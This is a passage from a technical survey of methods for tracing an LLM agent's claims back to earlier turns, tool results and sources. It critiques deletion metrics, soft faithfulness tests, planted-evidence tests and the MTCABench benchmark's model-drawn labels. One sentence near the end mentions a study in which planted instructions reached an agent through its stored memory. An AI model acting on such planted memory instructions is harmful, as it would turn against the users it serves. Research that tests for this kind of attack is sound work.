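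One could try to join separate graphs, much as Tokengeist joins turns. The first graph would trace "full" in turn 28 back to "eligible" in turn 24. A second, built from the text before "eligible", would trace that word back to the insurance record and the health reason. If either of these came from a tool, the trace would continue from the call's arguments.

Joining the graphs assumes that a word's influence can be divided among its sources in proportion to their contributions to the word's score. But a contribution to the score may have made little practical difference. If "eligible" already had a probability of 0.99 without the health reason, the health reason could have a strong edge to the word and still have been unnecessary.

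Some influence could also count twice. The first graph may already connect the insurance record to "full", through features the model computed over the word "eligible". The second graph adds the record's influence on the choice of "eligible". These two influences correspond to Pearl's direct and indirect effects, which don't have to add up to the total effect, as the refund example showed.

The graphs would be easiest to combine if the earlier text stayed the same. Later tokens can't change the internal states at earlier positions, so features on the shared text would be identical in both graphs. If the software dropped old reasoning or cleared a tool result between turns, the same words would have different states in each graph, and a feature in one might have no counterpart in the other.

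Losses would also compound along the chain. If pruning removes 20% of the explained behaviour from each graph and the losses are independent, four graphs in a row keep 41% of it. A log or a fixed rule would still have to link each tool result to its call.

A less ambitious design would use turn-level tracing to find two or three relevant turns, then build graphs for a few important words. The model would still read the full transcript, because shortening it would change the attention weights, but the graphs would include only features from the chosen turns and group everything else into one untraced remainder. This could show whether the model used the eligibility judgement or worked out eligibility again. Any mistake in choosing the turns would carry over to the graphs, and nobody seems to have tested this design.

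### Complete accounts or tools that work sooner

The teams that developed much of this research have become less committed to complete explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens.

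The team still appears to be interested in attribution. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context drove the decision. An investigator may not need a complete circuit to answer these questions. It could be enough to know that a feature for "the user has authorised this" was active just before a refund, and that changing one sentence in an email switches it off.

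Internal methods are also worth developing further because models don't always write out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Methods that trace influence between written steps need those steps to be in the transcript. If an agent reads an insurance record and a policy, then decides on a refund without writing anything in between, those methods can still identify both documents, but explaining how the model combined them requires looking inside the network.

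## How are these attributions tested, and what do the tests show?

Researchers test attributions indirectly because nobody has a record of what caused a model's answer. Some delete the text that a method ranked highest and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Others hide a fact in a long text and check whether the method finds it, or compare the method's output with a graph that annotators drew. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

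### Deleting the highest-ranked text first

A deletion test removes sources in the order a method ranked them and records the answer's probability after each removal. RISE is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Let pₖ be the probability after removing k of n sources. A common approach is to rescale the curve so that it runs from 1 to 0, then add up the area:

$$r_k = \frac{p_k - p_n}{p_0 - p_n}, \qquad \text{RISE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{r_{k-1}+r_k}{2}$$

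In the earlier example, three sources add 3, 1 and 0 to an answer's log-odds. The answer's probability is 0.88 with all three, 0.27 without the first, 0.73 without the second and 0.12 with only the third.

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, second, third | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| second, first, third | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
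| third, second, first | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 |

A random order averages 0.50 here, and no order can score below 0.23. If a prompt had 20 sentences and only one mattered, the best possible score would be 0.025. A RISE of 0.23 could therefore be perfect on one prompt and poor on another, so RISE is useful only for comparing methods on the same prompts.

In their work on VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues point out that RISE depends only on the ranking of the sources. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores. If mₖ is the share of the credit that remains after k removals, MAS adds the gap between rₖ and mₖ to the curve before taking the area. Suppose two methods rank the three sources correctly, but one gives them 75%, 25% and 0% of the credit and the other gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Both have a RISE of 0.23, but their MAS values are 0.25 and 0.37. The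 sizes of the attribution scores matter most when a method such as CAGE multiplies them along a path.

Not all papers compute these scores the same way. *FRInGe* (2026), which explains image classifiers, replaces the deletion curve with its running minimum, so a later rise in confidence doesn't worsen the score. MAS scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

The top-k log-probability drop is simpler, because it removes only the k highest-ranked sources and measures the total fall. In the example, the drop is 1.19 for k = 1 and 2.00 for k = 2. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a comparison with k = 3 in which the drop was 0.917 for its own method, 0.879 for SHAP, 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choices. All three methods found influential text, and the differences between them are small compared with their advantage over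 random choices.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a rank correlation, the linear datamodeling score. They remove random sets of sources, predict each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and check whether the predictions rank the results correctly. A method can do well only if its scores are roughly right for all the sources, not just the highest-scoring ones.

The two documents about the bridge's opening year show how these measures handle copies. Either document is enough for the answer, so the top-1 drop is zero whichever one a method ranks first. If a method scores each document 0.4, the rank correlation over all four combinations is 0.82 rather than 1, because the scores wrongly predict that two documents are better than one. Leave-one-out scores both documents zero, so it predicts no differences between the combinations and the correlation is undefined.

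Dividing the context more finely also makes prediction harder. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its rank correlations were lower than for sentences. They suggest that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that dependence.

A good deletion score shows that the highly ranked text directly affected the recorded answer, but not that the agent would have acted differently without it.

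### When the method and the test make the same calculation

Like DeltaTrace and AttriCoT, some older methods calculate almost what the test measures. Leave-one-out always gets the best possible top-1 drop, because its highest-scoring source is by definition the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most. ContextCite fits its weights to random ablations, and the rank correlation then tests those weights on random ablations. This overlap is legitimate, because the effect of ablation may be exactly what the user wants to know. But high scores on these tests are weak evidence that the methods reveal anything beyond that effect.

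Walker and Ewetz report two kinds of test on the same arithmetic problems, so we can see whether the tests agree. The deletion test replaces sentences with end-of-sequence markers. The other test measures coverage, which is the share of necessary sentences that received about the right amount of credit. The results are for Qwen3 8B, using CAGE to add up the paths.

| Base scorer | How it scores a sentence | RISE (lower is better) | Coverage |
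|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | replaces it with another model's guesses | 0.149 | 44% |
| Perturbation | replaces it with end-of-sequence markers | 0.154 | 43% |
| Context Length Probing | the same, but compares all possible next words | 0.158 | 45% |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients | 0.196 | 58% |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | multiplies the two | 0.218 | 40% |

The three scorers that replace text do best on the deletion test, while Integrated Gradients has the best coverage. Using the same marker as the test can't fully explain their deletion results, because ReAGent fills the gaps with plausible words and still has the lowest RISE. They may do well because they resemble the test, or because they are better at finding influential sentences.

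The coverage measure also has a flaw. In Walker and Ewetz's example, irrelevant sentences alternate with necessary ones. With three necessary sentences and two irrelevant ones, a method that can't tell them apart and gives each 20% would score 100%, because the measure accepts any share between 17% and 50% for a necessary sentence. The best result in the paper is 64%. The irrelevant sentences also read "Unrelated sentence.", so they hardly test whether a method can ignore a plausible distraction.

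Deletion tests also have the same problem as ablation: they give the model unnatural inputs. The problem gets worse as more is deleted, and by the end the prompt is mostly markers or gaps. A method that ranks tool calls highly could look faithful only because removing them breaks the conversation.

### Keeping the same number of words

One response is to use soft tests, which perturb the input more gently. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replace the rest with zeros. Soft-NS measures sufficiency, or how close the model's predictions stay to the originals when high-scoring words tend to remain. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, or how far the predictions move when those words tend to be removed. Higher values are better for both.

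Huang and Chan (2026) report in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these tests favor methods with higher average attribution scores. Such methods keep more words, so the model's predictions stay closer to the originals even if the words were badly chosen. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, kept 18 to 20. The random scores also did better on Soft-NS, with 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

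Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising every score s to a power α before the test:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of words and π is the share of words to keep. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.42 without changing their order. If every method's scores have the same average, every method keeps the same number of words in expectation. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

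After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency with both models in the main comparison, as they should. But three of seven existing methods had worse average comprehensiveness than random scores with one model, and two did with the other. Most methods also beat random only when more than half the words were involved. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words or because the methods rank the most important words badly.

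That result matters for transcripts, where the aim is usually to show someone a few sentences out of hundreds. But the tests scored single words, and a review with half its words missing at random is hard to follow. Choosing whole sentences might work better. The correction also doesn't fix the other problem, since a word replaced by zeros is still unlike anything in ordinary text.

### Hiding the evidence in advance

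Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting the evidence themselves. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, they hide one or more facts in a long text and ask the model about them. If the fact is a random number, the model can't have learned it in training, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the planted sentence. Researchers then check how high the attribution method ranks that sentence.

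A common measure is the share of planted words that an attribution method ranks in the top tenth, which would be about 10% for a random ranking. On this measure, neither FlashTrace nor DeltaTrace did much better than chance when Liang and colleagues tested them on retrieving eight keys.

Variable tracking adds intermediate steps. A long text might contain "A = 417" on one page, "B = A" on another and "C = B" on a third, and the model has to give the value of C. To explain the answer, an attribution method has to find all three lines. A conversation transcript can contain a similar chain of dependencies, but researchers write every step in the test, while in a conversation the model writes some steps itself and may restate, round or misread a value.

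As with planted attacks, the wording often makes the evidence easy to find, since the question may repeat words from the sentence that answers it. A high score shows that a method can find a distinctive fact the answer depends on. The eligibility judgement in the airline conversation is not based on a single sentence stating such a fact.

### HETA and long-range distractors

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses planted distractors to test a method for attributing single tokens. HETA first uses attention to estimate which words can influence the next one. It then weights those words by how sharply the prediction curves when a word's embedding changes and by how much the prediction changes when the word is masked. The curvature measure can detect an influence where the ordinary gradient is zero.

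The Long-Range Agreement tests insert unrelated sentences between two connected words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". A good method should still credit "Japan" when the model predicts "Tokyo". For another test, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages by joining part of a story to a science text and adding a question about the science. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence says photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. The method has to explain the first word of the answer.

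GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the necessary words, and Pramanik and colleagues kept those that both had marked. Two people then labelled 200 of the passages by hand. About 93% of the words the models marked were correct, and the models found about 88% of the words they should have. The labels are good, but the task is easy. Only one half of the passage mentions photosynthesis, so comparing the passage's words with the question would be enough to choose the right half.

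The reported Dependent Sentence Attribution scores are hard to interpret. As defined, the metric scales all the credit to add up to 1, then subtracts the credit on the story from the credit on the marked science words. The result can't exceed 1, but HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10, so Pramanik and colleagues must have used some other scaling or formula. The order of the methods may still be right, but these scores don't show how large the gaps between them are.

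HETA's lead also depends heavily on the measure. On Long-Range Agreement with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, six times ReAGent's 1.68. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60 and ReAGent 0.57 (here higher is better). The smaller lead seems safer to rely on, because the Soft-NC figures lack Huang and Chan's correction and HETA may therefore have removed more words than the other methods.

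The "long-range" inputs were also short compared with the TauBench conversations, which average about 7,000 tokens. Most were 512 to 1,024 tokens long, and none exceeded 2,048. To reduce the compute needed for the longer inputs, Pramanik and colleagues split them into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. They acknowledge that this can miss influences that span several windows, and such influences are common in a transcript.

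### 3,970 claims with labelled sources

MTCABench, the benchmark Tang and colleagues built to test Tokengeist, is much closer to real use. It has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, 109 from ConFETTI and 576 from TauBench. The longest path from a claim to a source has 17 steps.

1. GPT-5.4 chose 5 to 8 claims per conversation from the assistant's turns, favouring specific facts.
2. Four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol) each drew a graph for every claim, tracing it back until every path ended at an original source.
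3. Software checked the graphs for errors of form, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited turn or an arrow to a later turn.
4. If at least two graphs for a claim contained exactly the same turns, the software preferred those and released the first one, in a fixed order, that passed the checks.
5. One of the researchers settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

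Tang and colleagues report span F1 in addition to edge F1, node F1 and source recall. Span F1 compares the words the method picked out in each turn with the words the annotators quoted.

Suppose a method traces the airline's refund claim from turn 28 to the cancellation notice in turn 27, then to the judgement in turn 24, and then to the health reason in turn 23. If we count the lookup as one call, the annotated graph has five arrows. Only one of the method's three arrows, from turn 24 to turn 23, is correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/5 and edge F1 is 0.25. Leaving out the claim's own turn, two of the method's three turns are among the five correct ones, so node F1 is 0.50. The method found one of the two original sources, so source recall is 0.50.

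For span F1, suppose the method returned ten words in each of the two correct turns, but the annotators quoted only four of them. Each of these turns scores 0.57 and the three missing turns score zero, so the average over all five is 0.23. Span F1 is usually the lowest of the four measures because a method has to find both the right turn and the right words in it.

### How far the annotators agreed

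GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol followed the same instructions, and their graphs agreed with each other at a node F1 of 0.91 to 0.93. GPT-5.4 followed an earlier version of the instructions, and its graphs agreed with theirs at 0.85 to 0.86. For 98.9% of the claims that all three annotated, at least two of the graphs agreed at a node F1 of 0.8 or higher.

Three of the researchers reviewed GPT-5.4's graphs for 100 claims before the other three models drew theirs. They judged 95% to be correct or to have only minor issues. All three gave the same verdict on 64 of the 100, and most of the disagreements were about whether a graph was correct or had a minor issue. They report a kappa of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement, but it measures their agreement after they had worked through the 36 disagreements, so it doesn't show how often people would agree independently.

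The review also doesn't directly check the released labels, many of which came from other models and later instructions. GPT-5.4's graphs had errors of form in 18.9% of cases, and the final set has none, but a graph without such errors can still cite the wrong turn.

A larger gap is that the vote and the agreement figures compare only the turns in each graph, not the arrows between them, even though edge F1 is the benchmark's main measure. Two annotators who chose the same turns but connected them differently would still score as full agreement. It is therefore unclear how high an edge F1 a perfect method could reach. The four annotators are also all OpenAI models, so they may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

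Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no person drew a graph from scratch. Annotating almost 4,000 claims by hand, some with paths of a dozen steps or more, would take a great deal of work, but 50 graphs drawn by people who hadn't seen the models' versions would have been a useful addition.

In 86 of ConFETTI's 506 function-calling turns, the user gave a date without a year, although the expected answer included one. The researchers added the year to the user's message so that the answer would have a source. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes a case that will occur in practice, in which the model fills in a value that nobody supplied.

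### Checking links by experiment

For tool calls, researchers can sometimes replace annotation with an experiment. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns records of agent runs into reusable workflows, tests a rule for finding which login produced the access token used in a later call. The rule picks the most recent login to the same app. It found 546 of 563 links, with four false ones.

According to the paper, the labels behind these excellent figures aren't independent of the rule. The real tokens were hidden in the logs, so the researchers filled in new ones when they replayed the runs. They preferred a token from the same app's login, which is also where the rule searches. All 563 links were of this type, so the test didn't cover customer numbers or file names.

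The paper proposes withholding or swapping a token and checking whether the simulated app rejects the call, which would establish the link without an annotator. MTCABench could use the same approach for its lookup chains, by changing the user ID in turn 3 and checking whether the database returns a different record. It wouldn't work as well for the judgement in turn 24, because the agent might write something slightly different every time.

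### Where the tests disagree

Even with perfect labels, the tests would often give different results because they measure different things. The table shows the likely result of each test for three turns before the refund claim.

| Earlier turn | Delete it and keep all later text | Look it up in an annotated graph | Rerun the agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the user ID | hardly any change | an original source | no record, and probably no refund claim |
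| 24, the eligibility judgement | the claim becomes less likely | an intermediate step | the agent may reach the same judgement again |
| 27, the cancellation notice | the claim may become less likely | not a dependency | the agent may wait before promising a refund |

A method that ranked the user ID first would score well on source recall and badly on RISE. Ranking the cancellation notice first could have the opposite effect. MTCABench's instructions exclude a turn that only triggers the next one, unless it is the request that the next one answers. If the notice did lead the agent to promise the refund, a method that credited it would lose points on source recall for correctly identifying what influenced the model.

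In a small experiment, Tang and colleagues took 19 claims in which the agent had stated a wrong value and replaced each value with the correct one, leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. For example, they changed an appointment's end time from "02:00 PM" to "02:00 AM" to match an earlier tool result. Recursion with attention reached a node F1 of 0.79 on the corrected claims, compared with 0.38 for a single pass. But the agent never wrote the corrected claims, so nothing in the conversation caused them. The experiment shows that Tokengeist can find the evidence for a statement, and that the labels reward this. Finding evidence is useful for checking facts, but it is a different task from explaining what the agent did.

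Results can also change with the model that reads the text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how deleting parts of a prompt affected different models. The median agreement between two models' attributions was 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for single words (1 is full agreement). When an open model was used in place of a closed one, the median for sentences was 0.40. The open models agreed well on how strongly each deletion disturbed the output (0.84), but poorly on the direction of the change (0.20), which determines whether a sentence counts for or against the answer. A deletion test on a small open model can therefore show that an attribution is faithful to that model without showing that it is faithful to the GPT-4.1 agent that wrote the conversation.

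### Longer histories, stored memory and several agents

MTCABench covers English text only, and its longest TauBench conversation has 12,495 tokens. Tang and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't cover very long sessions with persistent memory or work split between several agents. The deletion and planted-evidence tests described here don't cover these settings either, although the AgentTracer study included a small trial in which planted instructions reached an agent through its memory.

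Planted evidence looks like the easiest test to extend. Researchers could give an agent an invented account number in one session, have it save the number to memory, and ask a second agent to use it a week later. They would know the correct path because they arranged it. They could then change the number at each step and see which later actions change.

Labelled graphs would be harder to extend. To draw one, an annotator would have to read every session and every agent's transcript. Language models drew the graphs for MTCABench, but they also tend to lose track of information in long conversations. So the labels would probably be least reliable for the longest histories, where people most need help finding a source.
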